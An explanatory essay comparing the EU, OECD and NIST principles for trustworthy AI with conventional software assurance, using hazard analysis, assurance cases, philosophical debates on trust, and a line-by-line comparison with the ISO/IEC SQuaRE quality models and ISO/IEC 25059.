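# Do Principles for Trustworthy AI Add Anything to Conventional Software Assurance?

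## What are the two things being compared?

Since about 2019, governments, international organisations and expert groups have used the term "trustworthy AI" for AI systems that deserve people's reliance. They have published short lists of principles for such systems, covering matters as different as resistance to attack, fairness between groups of people and the chance to seek redress. Software assurance uses evidence and argument to justify confidence that a software system has its required properties. Engineers developed it for aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and medical devices decades before anyone drew up principles for AI, and they still apply it wherever a software failure could kill someone.

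### Principles for trustworthy AI

One of the most influential lists comes from the European Union. In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final text in April 2019. Under the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a trustworthy system is lawful, ethical and robust, the last of these in a social as well as a technical sense. The guidelines rest on four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a given result. From these the group derived seven requirements:

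- Human agency and oversight. People should be able to make informed decisions, and someone should supervise the system. That person may approve individual decisions ("in the loop"), monitor the system and step in when needed ("on the loop"), or decide whether and when to use it at all ("in command").
- Technical robustness and safety. The system should withstand attack, have a fallback plan, and be accurate, reliable and reproducible.
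- Privacy and data governance. Beyond data protection, this covers the quality and integrity of the data and control over who has access to it.
- Transparency. Developers should be able to trace how a result came about and explain it in terms that suit the listener. People should know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The system should be free of unfair bias and accessible to people with disabilities, and its makers should involve those it affects throughout its life.
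- Societal and environmental well-being. The system should benefit all human beings, including future generations, and its makers should consider its effects on the environment and other living things.
- Accountability. Someone should answer for the system and its results, auditors should be able to examine it, and people it has harmed should have a way to obtain redress.

The list mixes different kinds of things. Reproducibility is a property of a program's behaviour, redress is something a company or public office provides, and benefit to future generations is an effect on the world that no one can determine from the code. None of the seven comes with a number or a pass mark. To make them easier to apply, the group attached a list of assessment questions, which organisations tried out between June and December 2019. The revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), appeared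 in July 2020. Developers and deployers use it to assess their own systems.

Other bodies' lists overlap heavily with this one. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted five principles that cover similar ground under broader headings. Fairness and privacy, for example, both come under human rights and democratic values. 47 governments and other adherents now subscribe to the principles. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics that are closer to engineering. It treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the others, takes several definitions from international technical standards, and has no separate entry for human oversight or the environment.

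### Software assurance

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) describes the aim of assurance as making it rational to believe a claim about a system, and highly likely that later experience will confirm it. The work begins with hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways in which a system, its users and its surroundings could together cause harm. A hazard is a circumstance that carries an unacceptable risk of harm.

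Suppose a team is building the door controller for a commuter train. In HAZOP, an established technique for finding hazards, the team applies guidewords to each output of the controller, asking what would happen if it were wrong, late or absent. If the release signal is wrong, the doors may open while the train is travelling at speed, and a passenger may fall out. If the signal is absent when a carriage fills with smoke, passengers cannot escape. The team might add an emergency handle for use in smoke, but someone could pull it while the train is moving, so the team must then analyse that new hazard too. Bloomfield and Rushby expect AI to need further guidewords, including "is biased" and "is a lie".

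After some rounds of this, the team can write requirements. A requirement concerns the world outside the computer, for example that the doors shall not open unless the train is standing at a platform. A specification concerns the system's own behaviour, for example that the controller shall send the release signal only while the speed input reads zero, the platform detector is on and the driver is pressing the button. Meeting the specification satisfies the requirement only if certain assumptions about the environment hold. Bloomfield and Rushby regard these assumptions as often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the job. One assumption here is that a speed reading of zero means the train is stationary. If the sensor counts turns of the wheels, and the wheels lock on an icy rail, the reading is zero while the train slides into the station. A controller that met its specification could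 then open the doors too soon.

This is why engineers separate verification from validation. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, while validation means showing that the requirements are right for the people and setting concerned. The icy rail is a validation problem, and so is the passenger in a wheelchair who needs longer to board than the team allowed. Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification further. The team must show that the specification delivers the requirements, given the assumptions, that the program delivers the specification, and that any code without a basis in the requirements is harmless. An example of such code is a maintenance routine that opens and closes all the doors in the depot and must never run in service.

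Functional requirements state what a system does, such as opening the doors on command. Non-functional requirements state how well it must do it, such as how often it may fail, how fully it must resist tampering, and how easily a technician can repair it. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish quality models that list such properties. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides an influential academic list, which groups availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability under dependability, and adds confidentiality for security. According to the paper, a specification should state how frequent and how severe failures may be, for which kinds of fault and in which environment. NIST, by contrast, leaves both the measures and the thresholds for its characteristics to human judgement in each case.

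Avižienis and colleagues also set the field's terms for things going wrong. A fault is a cause, an error is an incorrect internal state, and a failure is a departure from correct service that a user can observe. Suppose a programmer writes the door software to treat a missing speed signal as zero. This fault may lie dormant for years. Then a cable breaks, and the controller's memory records a moving train as stationary, which is an error. If the doors then open, the system has failed. If a second sensor disagrees with the first and the controller keeps the doors shut, it has tolerated the fault. Avižienis and colleagues count a service as failing when it breaks its specification, and also when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The second condition matters for any comparison with AI principles.

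How much evidence a team needs depends on how much harm a failure could do. Industry standards express this as integrity levels. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four, and the higher levels require lower failure rates and more rigorous methods. Commercial aviation is near the top of the scale, with a target of no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Testing alone cannot establish such a low rate. If all we know is that a system has run for n hours without a failure, the chance of another n failure-free hours is only about even, so the test would have to run for around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how knowledge of the design can reduce the testing needed. If engineers have examined a system closely enough to be 95% confident that it contains no faults, n hours of testing without a failure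 can support a prediction of roughly 10n more failure-free hours. Operators can then extend the prediction year by year as they gain experience with the system.

An assurance case brings all this together in a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. For the train doors, the top claim might be that the controller will not open the doors of a moving train more than once in a hundred million hours. This would depend on narrower claims, such as that the team has found the hazards that matter, the specification excludes each of them, the program meets the specification, and the sensors are as reliable as the team assumed. Each narrower claim rests on evidence such as records of the hazard analysis, trials on icy track, a mathematical analysis of the code, or the sensors' repair history. Reviewers then look for doubts that would undermine the argument. For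 example, they might ask about locked wheels and find that the team ran no trial on ice.

### Two meanings of "trustworthy"

Engineers of critical systems used the word "trustworthy" in their own sense long before the AI principles appeared. The National Research Council's *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999) defines a trustworthy networked system as one that does what is required, and nothing else, despite disruption, human error and hostile attack. It includes correctness, security, reliability, safety and survivability among the dimensions of trustworthiness. Five years later Avižienis and colleagues compared the goals of trustworthiness and dependability and the threats they address, and concluded that the two were essentially equivalent. They also complained of a confusing stream of "purportedly 'new' concepts" for things that the field had already named. Some engineers now make much the same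 complaint about AI principles.

The word reached a wider public through Microsoft. On 15 January 2002, with security problems eroding confidence in the company's products, Bill Gates sent all full-time staff a memo headed "Trustworthy computing". The Register, a technology news site, printed it in full and raised the possibility that it was a "PR smokescreen". Microsoft (2012) recalled that Gates wanted software to be as dependable as electricity, water and the telephone. Microsoft (2003) named the programme's four pillars as security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. The last is a quality of a company, not of its code, so even this early list went beyond what a software engineer could test. In the same decade, the US National Science Foundation ran a series of research programmes under similar names, beginning with Trusted Computing in 2001.

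In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020), a computer scientist who had reviewed the 1999 report, applied the word "trustworthy" to AI. Wing wrote that two decades of research had given the word a settled meaning in computing: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI systems, Wing kept those six and added accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and the ethical collection and use of data, with room for "others, yet to be identified". Wing expected some of these properties to conflict, since a developer might have to give up some accuracy to make a model fairer, and noted that some reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible with one another.

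Wing also argued that AI changes the task of verification. In formal verification, which relies on mathematical proof, engineers write the task as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that the system M has the property P in the environment E. The proof typically covers every possible input. For a model trained on data, Wing proposed D, M ⊨ P, where D stands for the data, including unseen data. This proof should cover only the kinds of data that the real world produces, because the model is only meant to work on those, and someone has to specify which kinds they are. For example, a recruiting tool trained on one group of applicants ought to be fair to later groups too, but proving that requires a formal account of how similar the later groups must be to the first. Wing accepted that it might never be possible to formalize transparency and ethics, and noted the same difficulty with usability, a property from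 the older list.

As a result, the two professions use "trustworthiness" to mean different things. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in a footnote that in their field trustworthiness is a synonym for dependability and safety is one part of it, while AI researchers tend to use "safety" for the general goal and "trustworthiness" for the means of reaching and assuring it. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer "dependability", partly because "trustworthy" sounds like a description of a person. Policy documents use "trustworthiness" for a wider set of values, and NIST makes explicit that an accurate and secure system can still fall short by being unfair or opaque. Individual terms have also changed in meaning. Avižienis and colleagues used "accountability" to mean a dependable record of who had performed an operation. In the EU guidelines it extends to audit, responsibility for outcomes and redress, so meeting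 the earlier definition is not enough to meet the later one.

Some engineers argue that the AI principles only restate conventional assurance. To them, fairness, human oversight and the other principles are ordinary requirements, which hazard analysis, validation and assurance cases can already handle once someone writes them down. Defenders of the principles reply that established practice has left out some of these properties, or has no adequate way to produce evidence for them when a system learns from data and affects people's lives.

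## What would make a principle distinctive?

We can't say whether the AI principles restate conventional assurance until we decide what would count as an addition. Philosophers and lawyers faced the same problem when computers, and later the internet, were new. Their disputes supply most of the tests we should apply to AI principles.

### Two earlier disputes

In the 1970s some philosophers began to treat computer ethics as a subject of its own. Sceptics wondered whether its problems were just old ones "in a new guise", as Johnson (2001) put it in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*. Moor (1985), in *What Is Computer Ethics?*, had offered a way to tell. Ordinary law and ethics already cover a burglar who steals an office computer, just as they would if the burglar took a typewriter. Computer ethics begins where the technology is essential to the problem and people are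 unsure what to do (a policy vacuum, in Moor's terms) or even how to describe the situation (a conceptual vacuum). In 1985, for example, people who wanted to protect a computer program disagreed about what a program was, and they had to settle that before they could write a sensible policy. If it was the expression of an idea, copyright could protect it, and if it was a process, a patent could.

Maner (1996), in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, set a stricter standard. A problem is unique to computing only if computers are essential to it, it depends on a property that only computers have, and it would not have arisen without them. Maner tested for this by looking for an analogy with another kind of machine that would let us apply the same moral judgement to the computer case. One example is a hospital computer system in Washington that counted the days since 1 January 1900 and stored the count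 in a space that could hold no number above 32,767. On 19 September 1989 the count reached 32,768, and the whole system collapsed. A car's mechanical odometer also runs out of digits, but it returns to zero while the engine and brakes go on working. Maner therefore rejected the analogy and counted the hospital's problem as unique to computing.

The philosopher Herman Tavani objected in 2002 that arguments like this move too quickly from technology to ethics. A computer may fail in a way that no other machine can, but the wrong involved, carelessly putting patients at risk, long predates computers. Maner acknowledged that after twenty years, the field still lacked enough new problems to define it.

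Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a US federal judge, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that the subject made no more sense than "the law of the horse". Courts hear cases about horse sales and about people kicked by horses, but he thought students should understand those cases by studying contracts and liability for injury, because a course on everything to do with horses would be shallow. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in 1999 that studying the internet did teach something general. A shopkeeper could usually see that a customer was a child and refuse to sell them pornography, but a website of the time could not tell who was a child. Software design therefore determined how far the law could be enforced, and lawyers who studied only the general rules tended to overlook design as a way of regulating people. In Lessig's view, a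 specialised field is worth having if it teaches people something they would otherwise miss.

The dispute reached AI policy in 2021, when the US Congress asked NIST for a risk framework. Stanford HAI's article *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021) describes advice from Andrew Grotto, who had helped guide NIST's earlier cybersecurity framework, and two colleagues. They urged NIST to start from a "rebuttable presumption" that the dangers of AI continue those of older technology, and to hold to it until someone shows otherwise. Grotto pointed out that credit scores could discriminate by race or gender long before lenders used AI. He accepted that some weaknesses are new. A vendor can usually patch a flaw in ordinary software, but an image classifier's weakness may lie in what it has learned, and attackers can exploit it with slightly distorted pictures. The presumption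 places the burden of proof on anyone who says that a principle is new. That is reasonable where engineers already have working methods, as long as the presumption can be rebutted in practice.

### Four tests and three baselines

Drawing on these disputes, we can put four questions to any principle:

- New property: could a system pass every existing requirement and still violate the principle? This is how one of Moor's vacuums would look to an engineer.
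- New evidence: would showing compliance take a kind of evidence that existing practice does not call for?
- Changed decision: would a developer, buyer or regulator do anything differently because of the principle? Lessig's defence of internet law suggests this one, since an insight that alters nobody's conduct is hard to tell from a new label.
- Specific to AI: would the same demand arise if older software, or a clerk with a rulebook, did the job? Maner's search for analogies is useful here.

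A principle may pass some of these tests and fail others. For instance, a principle that applies equally to a clerk is not specific to AI, but it may still expose a duty that software engineers have neglected everywhere. Tavani's objection is a reason to separate the question of whether a principle is specific to AI from the question about new properties, because a system can fail in a new way without raising a new concern.

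Three of the questions compare the principle with existing practice, but people mean different practices by "conventional assurance". On a narrow baseline, the team shows that the program conforms to its specification. On a middle baseline, the team also checks the specification against the standard quality models to see whether it omits anything, such as security or usability. The broad baseline is system safety engineering, which covers users, organisations and their surroundings.

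Bloomfield and Rushby argue for something like the broad baseline. They trace many disasters to engineers who drew the system's boundary around only the mechanism and its immediate users, such as the UK's Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted branch managers based on data from faulty accounting software. Analysts can draw the boundary more widely with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. They first agree with stakeholders on which losses are unacceptable, then trace how instructions and feedback between people, organisations and machines could lead to those losses even if every component works. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a machine-learning system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found hazards in both that nobody had recognised.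 Both sides can use this result, since the method was already established but the hazards had gone unnoticed until someone applied it.

### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

The EU guidelines say that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system. This is about the simplest duty on the list, yet developers have had little help with it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2020) matches each EU requirement with the documentation schemes and explanation methods then in use, but lists "N/A" in both columns for the duty to make AI systems identifiable as non-human.

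Suppose a dental practice installs a telephone assistant that books appointments in a natural human voice and never mentions that it is software. The specification requires it to offer only available slots, finish within three minutes and keep patients' details confidential, and it does. On the narrow baseline, disclosure is a new property. On the middle baseline, the nearest heading is usability, but mistaking the assistant for a person may well make it easier to use, since callers relax and speak normally. A team could work through every heading on the list and still not have the assistant tell callers that it is software.

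On the broad baseline, the answer depends on what the team counts as a loss. Suppose a caller mistakes an AI for a human receptionist and mentions a swelling that makes it hard to breathe, expecting the receptionist to react. The caller could come to serious harm, and a careful hazard analysis would find that danger. Another caller makes the same mistake but books a check-up, gets the right appointment and never learns that the receptionist was an AI. Analysts will record a loss in the second case only if someone has already decided that it is wrong to mislead people about what they are talking to.

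Little of the evidence is new. A tester can listen to a call and hear whether the assistant gives the notice. The practice can check whether callers understood it by asking a sample of them afterwards whom they spoke to, as usability testers have long done. If the assistant runs on a language model rather than a fixed script, the team should also try many ways of asking "Are you a real person?", since the answer may vary with the wording.

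The duty does change a decision, because the practice must add a sentence to every call even if some callers then hang up. Without the duty, only a team that had already listed deception as a loss would have added that sentence.

It is harder to say whether the duty is specific to AI. It makes sense only for machines, since a human receptionist has no reason to announce being human, but those machines need not learn from data. ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, followed hand-written rules, and some of its users still felt that it understood them. Older rules already forbid posing as a doctor or a police officer, and the same dislike of impostors extends fairly easily to a machine that poses as a person on the telephone. The duty therefore applies to any machine that can pass for a person, whatever technology it uses.

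### Why writing it down is not enough

A defender of conventional assurance could reply that disclosure was only a missing requirement, which can be added to the specification: "The assistant shall state within five seconds of answering that it is an automated system." A tester can verify that with a stopwatch. The defender would say the same of fairness, oversight and the other principles.

Conventional software assurance can adopt as a requirement any demand that can be put into words, including a new one. That does not show that assurance already included the demand, just as Parliament's ability to write a new tax into the tax code does not show that the old code already imposed it. If no conceivable principle could count as an addition, we learn nothing about these particular principles from the claim that they add nothing.

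A more useful claim is that a competent team following its usual methods would have written the requirement without ever having seen the principles. Researchers can test this claim by looking for the property in published standards, reading the requirements documents of past projects, or giving the same system to two teams and showing the principles to only one of them.

Even then, each side can get the answer it wants by choosing its baseline. Almost any principle looks new against the narrow baseline, because a specification contains only what its writers put into it. The broad baseline includes STPA, where a loss can be anything stakeholders value, so almost no principle looks new against it. The middle baseline gives a firmer answer because its lists are published and anyone can check them. The broad baseline is also fair if we compare principles with what safety engineers usually do,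 not with everything their methods would permit.

### Trust as a contract

A stronger version of the engineers' argument starts from what it means to trust an AI system. Jacovi and colleagues use a definition from sociology, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and A accepts being vulnerable to what B does. Trust is therefore only at issue when someone runs a risk. A loan officer who relies on a credit-scoring model is vulnerable in this sense, because a bad score could lead to a loan that the borrower never repays.

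"Best interest" is too vague to test, so Jacovi and colleagues replace it with a contract, an explicit statement of the behaviour that the person expects in a given context. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can fulfil it. The contract need not concern overall accuracy. The researchers imagine a model that is right only half the time but whose mistakes follow a pattern. Once an explanation reveals the pattern, users know which answers to believe and can trust the model on those.

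People's trust in a model is warranted only if the model's capability causes it. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this by measuring users' trust, making the model better or worse, and then measuring trust again. If trust stays the same, something else must be producing it, such as a polished interface.

*Trust in AI* (2022) turns the idea into a score, P(f fulfils C | E), which is the subjective probability that a model f will fulfil a contract C given the available evidence E about its behaviour. With "requirements" in place of "contract", this is very like the confidence that an assurance case is meant to justify.

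Bloomfield and Rushby make that replacement. They treat a breach of the contract as a hazard, and the person's vulnerability as the cost that a breach would impose. Contractual trustworthiness then "looks very much like assurance for dependability with the contract as its requirements". The whole argument runs as follows:

1. To trust an AI system is to expect it to keep a contract, at some risk to oneself.
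2. The system is trustworthy if it is capable of keeping that contract.
3. An explicit contract is a set of requirements, and any breach of it is a hazard.
4. Software assurance is the work of showing that a system meets its requirements and controls its hazards.
5. To show that an AI system is trustworthy is therefore to do software assurance.

Jacovi and colleagues also connect this to policy by saying that each of the EU's requirements can specify a useful contract. If so, the principles are headings under which someone writes requirements, and engineers can then work from those requirements. This is better than the remark that anything can be a requirement, because it explains why the engineers' methods should still apply. Critics can still dispute that we trust machines at all, or that there is a single contract to write down.

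### Can anyone trust a machine?

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the EU expert group, called the notion of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in 2019, arguing that only humans can be trustworthy. Ryan (2020) defends this view in *In AI We Trust*. On this account, when we trust people, we have confidence in them, believe them competent and make ourselves vulnerable to them. We also think they act out of goodwill or a sense of commitment to us, and we can feel betrayed if they let us down. AI systems can meet the first three conditions, but they have no motives and cannot betray anyone, just as a lift that breaks down can at most disappoint us.

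Ryan borrows an example of a sexist employer who treats women on the staff well only for fear of legal sanctions. The women can rely on this employer, but it would be a mistake to trust someone with such motives. Similarly, a person who expects a machine to keep a contract is relying on it rather than trusting it. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about diagnostic systems. Ryan also worries that a company that calls its self-driving car trustworthy may shift the blame for a crash from itself to the car.

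This seems to support the engineers, because if machines can only be reliable, dependability is the right word for them. But Ryan allows that we can trust the people and organisations behind an AI system, and several of the EU's requirements are about those people and organisations. For example, a company has the same duty to offer redress whether we call its product trustworthy or reliable. The evidence that it meets this duty will be in its complaints files, where a software tester would not normally look.

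Other philosophers have tried to defend the idea of trust in AI. Durán and Pozzi's (2025) survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, defines trust as reliance plus an "extra factor" and sorts the proposals by how they explain that factor. Some philosophers think AI systems have a minimal kind of agency, enough to bear commitments. Ferrario and colleagues think trusting a system means relying on it without monitoring it. Nickel thinks it means giving the system discretion, and he holds its designers answerable for how it uses that discretion. Sutrop thinks we trust only the designers and developers.

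The proposal about monitoring matters most for assurance. A doctor who stops double-checking a diagnostic tool will no longer catch its mistakes, so the hospital needs stronger evidence before it allows this. Most of the other disagreement is about who should answer for the system, and it barely changes the list of duties. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* argues that AI ethics is also about power and social justice, and that scholars should study the democratic side of how trust forms, which raises a difficulty the engineers' argument does not address.

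### Who writes the contract?

The argument refers to "the" contract, but even Jacovi and colleagues' loan example involves two people with different things to lose. The loan officer fears that a borrower will default, while the applicant fears being refused a loan he or she deserves, or being charged a higher interest rate on it.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 900 of them would repay. The bank's contract requires that no more than 3% of approved loans default. The model approves 500 applicants, of whom 15 default, so it meets this requirement exactly. It also rejects 415 people who would have repaid. An assurance case could show beyond reasonable doubt that the system is trustworthy to the bank's contract without mentioning those 415 people.

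For this reason, Singh and Singh (2022) argue in *Wasabi* that a system is trustworthy only for a particular party, context and purpose. They point out that borrowers cannot choose which algorithm assesses them. The people who depend on software that advises on prison sentences include the convict, the judge and the public, who may want different things from it.

Singh and Singh use *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* to show how such interests can conflict. A patient had told a psychiatrist that he planned to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychiatrist did not warn her or her parents, and the patient killed her two months later. The Supreme Court of California held that her parents could bring a claim against the psychiatrist for failing to warn. By keeping the secret, the psychiatrist was trustworthy to the patient but failed Tarasoff and her parents. The court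 had to decide which duty came first, and more evidence that the psychiatrist kept patients' secrets would not have helped it decide.

Writers on AI differ on who defines the contract. In *Trust in AI*, the person with access to the model defines it according to his or her own wishes. For a loan, this would normally be someone at the bank. Under the EU's AI Act, legislators define much of it. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, explain that a system counts as trustworthy under the Act as long as it keeps functioning in line with explicit requirements set in advance. They find this too coarse for the people who use such systems. A doctor may learn over many months when to believe a diagnostic tool. Then the manufacturer retrains it, and the same patient data produce a different result. The change may be within the limits that the original assessment allowed, so the law requires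 no new one, but the doctor's sense of when to believe the tool is out of date. The manufacturer has then broken the contract that the doctor thought was in force while still meeting the legislators' requirements.

General-purpose systems make the task harder, because their hazards depend on what people do with them. Bloomfield and Rushby ask what a useful contract for such a system would contain, and leave the question open. As one possible model, they consider the "constitution", a list of principles that Anthropic wrote for its chatbot Claude. They doubt that a safeguard could apply such general rules reliably. For instance, when someone asks a chatbot to rewrite an essay, the safeguard may be unable to tell whether the user is a foreign student who wants better English or a plagiarist.

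Engineers can reply that all this is already part of validation. Requirements that ignore the 415 applicants are wrong, they can say, and Avižienis and colleagues already count it as a failure when a specification does not adequately describe what a system is for. This is a good answer where everyone agrees on what the system is for. Passengers, airlines and manufacturers all want aircraft to stay in the air, and regulators can insist on it.

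Lenders and borrowers have no such agreement. The bank paid for the model and can sincerely say that its purpose is to limit defaults. Engineers can estimate how many good applicants the model turns away and find out whether they come mostly from one part of town. But they cannot use their methods to decide how many wrongful refusals are too many, or whether a rejected applicant is entitled to complain. Somebody else has to decide that, such as the client, a legislature or a group that writes principles. A principle can therefore add something when it protects people the client would have left out or names a loss the client would not have counted, even if engineers do all the later work by established methods. How often the AI principles do this depends on how many of those people and losses the existing standards already cover.

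## How much do existing software quality standards already cover?

The standard quality models are published, so anyone can compare them with the AI principles line by line. Soon after the EU guidelines appeared, one group of software engineers compared the EU's assessment questions with the quality models, and another looked for a software engineering technique to match each of the guidelines' seven requirements. ISO and IEC later wrote a quality model specifically for AI, and had to decide which of the principles to include.

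### Comparing the EU's questions with the quality models

*Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kuwajima and Ishikawa, 2019) made the more systematic comparison. SQuaRE is the ISO/IEC 25000 series of standards, which contains the quality models. Each model is a tree of quality characteristics. The product quality model describes the software itself. One of its branches runs from reliability to maturity and ends in a formula for the mean time between failures. A system that runs for 2,000 hours and fails four times scores 500 hours. A second model, quality in use, describes what happens when people work with the software, including risks to their health, their finances and the environment.

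Kuwajima and Ishikawa went through the questions in the trial version of the EU's assessment list and tried to match each group of questions to an entry in these trees. They proposed four additions:

- Risk to human autonomy, as a new entry in quality in use beside the risks to health and finances. It covers harm to fundamental rights, unintended interference with people's decisions, and failure to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The dental practice's telephone assistant would have violated this entry.
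- Collaboratability, as a wider version of usability. People used to give software commands, but now they also expect it to act on its own while they understand it and keep control. The new entry would include controllability, explainability and how well the person and the system work together.
- Risk from unfair bias, also in quality in use.
- Privacy, as part of a characteristic renamed "security and privacy".

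The models already covered fallback plans, general safety, most of reliability, access for people with disabilities and, under security, part of data governance. Kuwajima and Ishikawa set aside six groups of questions because they concerned organisations or society rather than the system itself: stakeholder participation, social impact, effects on society and democracy, the reporting of negative impacts, the documentation of trade-offs, and redress.

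Of the 21 groups of questions the paper discusses, seven led to the four additions, five had at least a partial match, and six were set aside. The other three, on accuracy, traceability and auditability, needed separate treatment. Kuwajima and Ishikawa concluded that SQuaRE did not cover most of the guidelines.

This is strong evidence that the principles included properties missing from the middle baseline in 2019, because it comes from engineers who started from the standards and wanted to keep them. The size of the gap is less certain. SQuaRE already had an entry for operability, or how easily people can operate and control a product, where another reader might have placed some of the questions about human control. Two people made all the matches, and the paper reports no independent check.

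The gaps also differ in kind. A standards committee can add a branch for privacy or fairness to a product quality model without changing the rest, but it can't add one for redress, because a complaints office is not a quality of a software product. For the same reason, those six groups would be missing from any product quality model, however thorough.

### Matching a technique to each requirement

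In *Opening the Software Engineering Toolbox for the Assessment of Trustworthy AI*, Ahuja, Belaid and colleagues (2020) argue that AI systems are still mostly software, so fifty years of research on building and testing software should help to assess them. They suggest techniques for each of the seven requirements.

Existing standards match the AI principles well where a tester can work directly on the program or its data. When nobody can say exactly what the right output is, Ahuja and colleagues suggest testing robustness by comparing several systems built for the same task, or by changing an input and checking that the output moves in the right direction. For privacy, they name tools that measure how easily someone could identify the people in a data set.

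To assess fairness, Ahuja and colleagues borrow pairwise testing from software engineering. Suppose a medical data set records six attributes of each patient, such as age group and region, with four possible values for each. Few data sets contain all 4,096 possible combinations, but there are only 240 possible pairs of values, such as "over 70" with "rural north", and a program can quickly check that each pair occurs. Ahuja and colleagues report that tests covering all pairs have found over 95% of the faults in a wide range of software.

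Their own example of discrimination shows the limits of this check. A spirometer measures how much air a person can breathe out. For over a century, doctors have compared the result with a predicted value that was lower for black people. As a result, damaged lungs could look normal, and patients received little help from medical insurers. The predictions were low partly because researchers had collected data from black men who worked with cotton, and the lint had damaged their lungs. Black men were present in the data, so a check on race and age would have found nothing wrong. It could have exposed the problem only if somebody had also thought to record the men's work.

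The other matches are weaker. For human oversight, Ahuja and colleagues recommend well-designed interfaces and hope that simple test cases will help people understand how a system behaves, but they say this needs more research. For societal well-being, they turn to epidemiology. Researchers would treat the AI system like a medical intervention and use randomised trials, observational studies or focus groups to find out how it affects people's lives. These methods are respected, but they produce results only after people have been exposed to the system. Assurance is usually supposed to justify confidence before then.

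Ahuja and colleagues cover accountability most narrowly, discussing only people's control over their personal data. They propose logging who has consented to what on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. If a patient withdrew consent, the developers would retrain the model without that patient's data and give the patient proof. A blockchain can show that someone made an entry saying "model retrained" but not that the entry is true, and it does nothing for a person whom the model has wrongly refused treatment. Ahuja and colleagues end the paper by asking whether existing tools are enough and how engineers could agree on acceptance criteria.

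### What the standards bodies added

In June 2023 the standards bodies published their own extension of SQuaRE, numbered ISO/IEC 25059. The introduction to ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2023) accepts that AI systems need properties beyond those of conventional software, since they can replace human decision-making, work from incomplete data and change during operation. The standard adds five entries to the product quality model:

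- User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately, and in time, in what the system does.
- Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm.
- Robustness is the degree to which the system keeps giving correct results "under any circumstances", including when inputs are unfamiliar, biased or hostile.
- Transparency is the degree to which appropriate information about the system reaches the relevant stakeholders.
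- Functional adaptability is the degree to which the system can learn from data or from its own earlier actions and use this in later predictions.

ISO/IEC also noted under functional correctness, an older entry, that AI systems do not usually give correct results in every circumstance. European standards bodies adopted the text unchanged in August 2024 as ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024).

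The new entries on control and transparency resemble the parts of collaboratability that Kuwajima and Ishikawa had proposed. Their other three suggestions, autonomy, fairness and privacy, have no entries of their own. The standard groups them under "societal and ethical risk mitigation", a single new entry in quality in use, which it defines only as the degree to which a system mitigates potential risk to society. According to a note, this includes accountability, fairness, transparency, privacy, human control of technology, professional responsibility, community involvement, respect for the rule of law and labour practices, among other things. Most of the ethical content of the EU's seven requirements appears in that note.

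A second edition is being drafted. CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), the European version of the draft, aligns the standard with the 2023 editions of the general quality models, which renamed usability "interaction capability" and include safety as a characteristic. It adds environmental sustainability to the product model and environmental risk mitigation to quality in use. It also has a new model for AI services, which includes traceability, adaptability and customisation. It leaves the long note on societal and ethical risk unchanged.

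The draft still has no entries for privacy or fairness. Its closest entry to fairness is inclusivity, which comes from the general model and concerns whether people of different backgrounds can use the product. A product can be inclusive in this sense and still treat people unfairly. For example, a bank's online form can be easy for everyone to fill in while the model behind it rejects good applicants from one part of town.

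ISO members finished voting on the draft on 12 March 2026. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a reference page on software quality standards, now lists it as a final draft, and CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date for the European version. Until ISO publishes the new edition, the 2023 edition remains current.

The table combines these comparisons. Its methods come from software engineering and neighbouring fields, and the last column lists the tasks and decisions they don't cover.

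| EU requirement | Established method | What it covers | What is left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Usability testing; tests of controls and emergency stops | Whether people can understand the controls and intervene in time | Whether the system manipulates people, and whether supervisors use their own judgement |
| Technical robustness and safety | Hazard analysis; reliability and security testing; fallback plans | Known faults, known attacks and a safe state to return to | How a learned component behaves on inputs that nobody foresaw |
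| Privacy and data governance | Access control; anonymisation; data quality measures | Who can read the data, how easily someone could identify a person, and errors in the data | Whether the purpose is acceptable, and what a trained model retains |
| Transparency | Technical documentation; logs; model cards | How developers built and tested the system, and its known limits | Why a learned component gave a particular result, in terms the person affected can use |
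| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Accessibility testing; pairwise checks of data | Whether people can use the system, and whether groups appear in the data | Which differences in treatment are unfair, and who takes part in the design |
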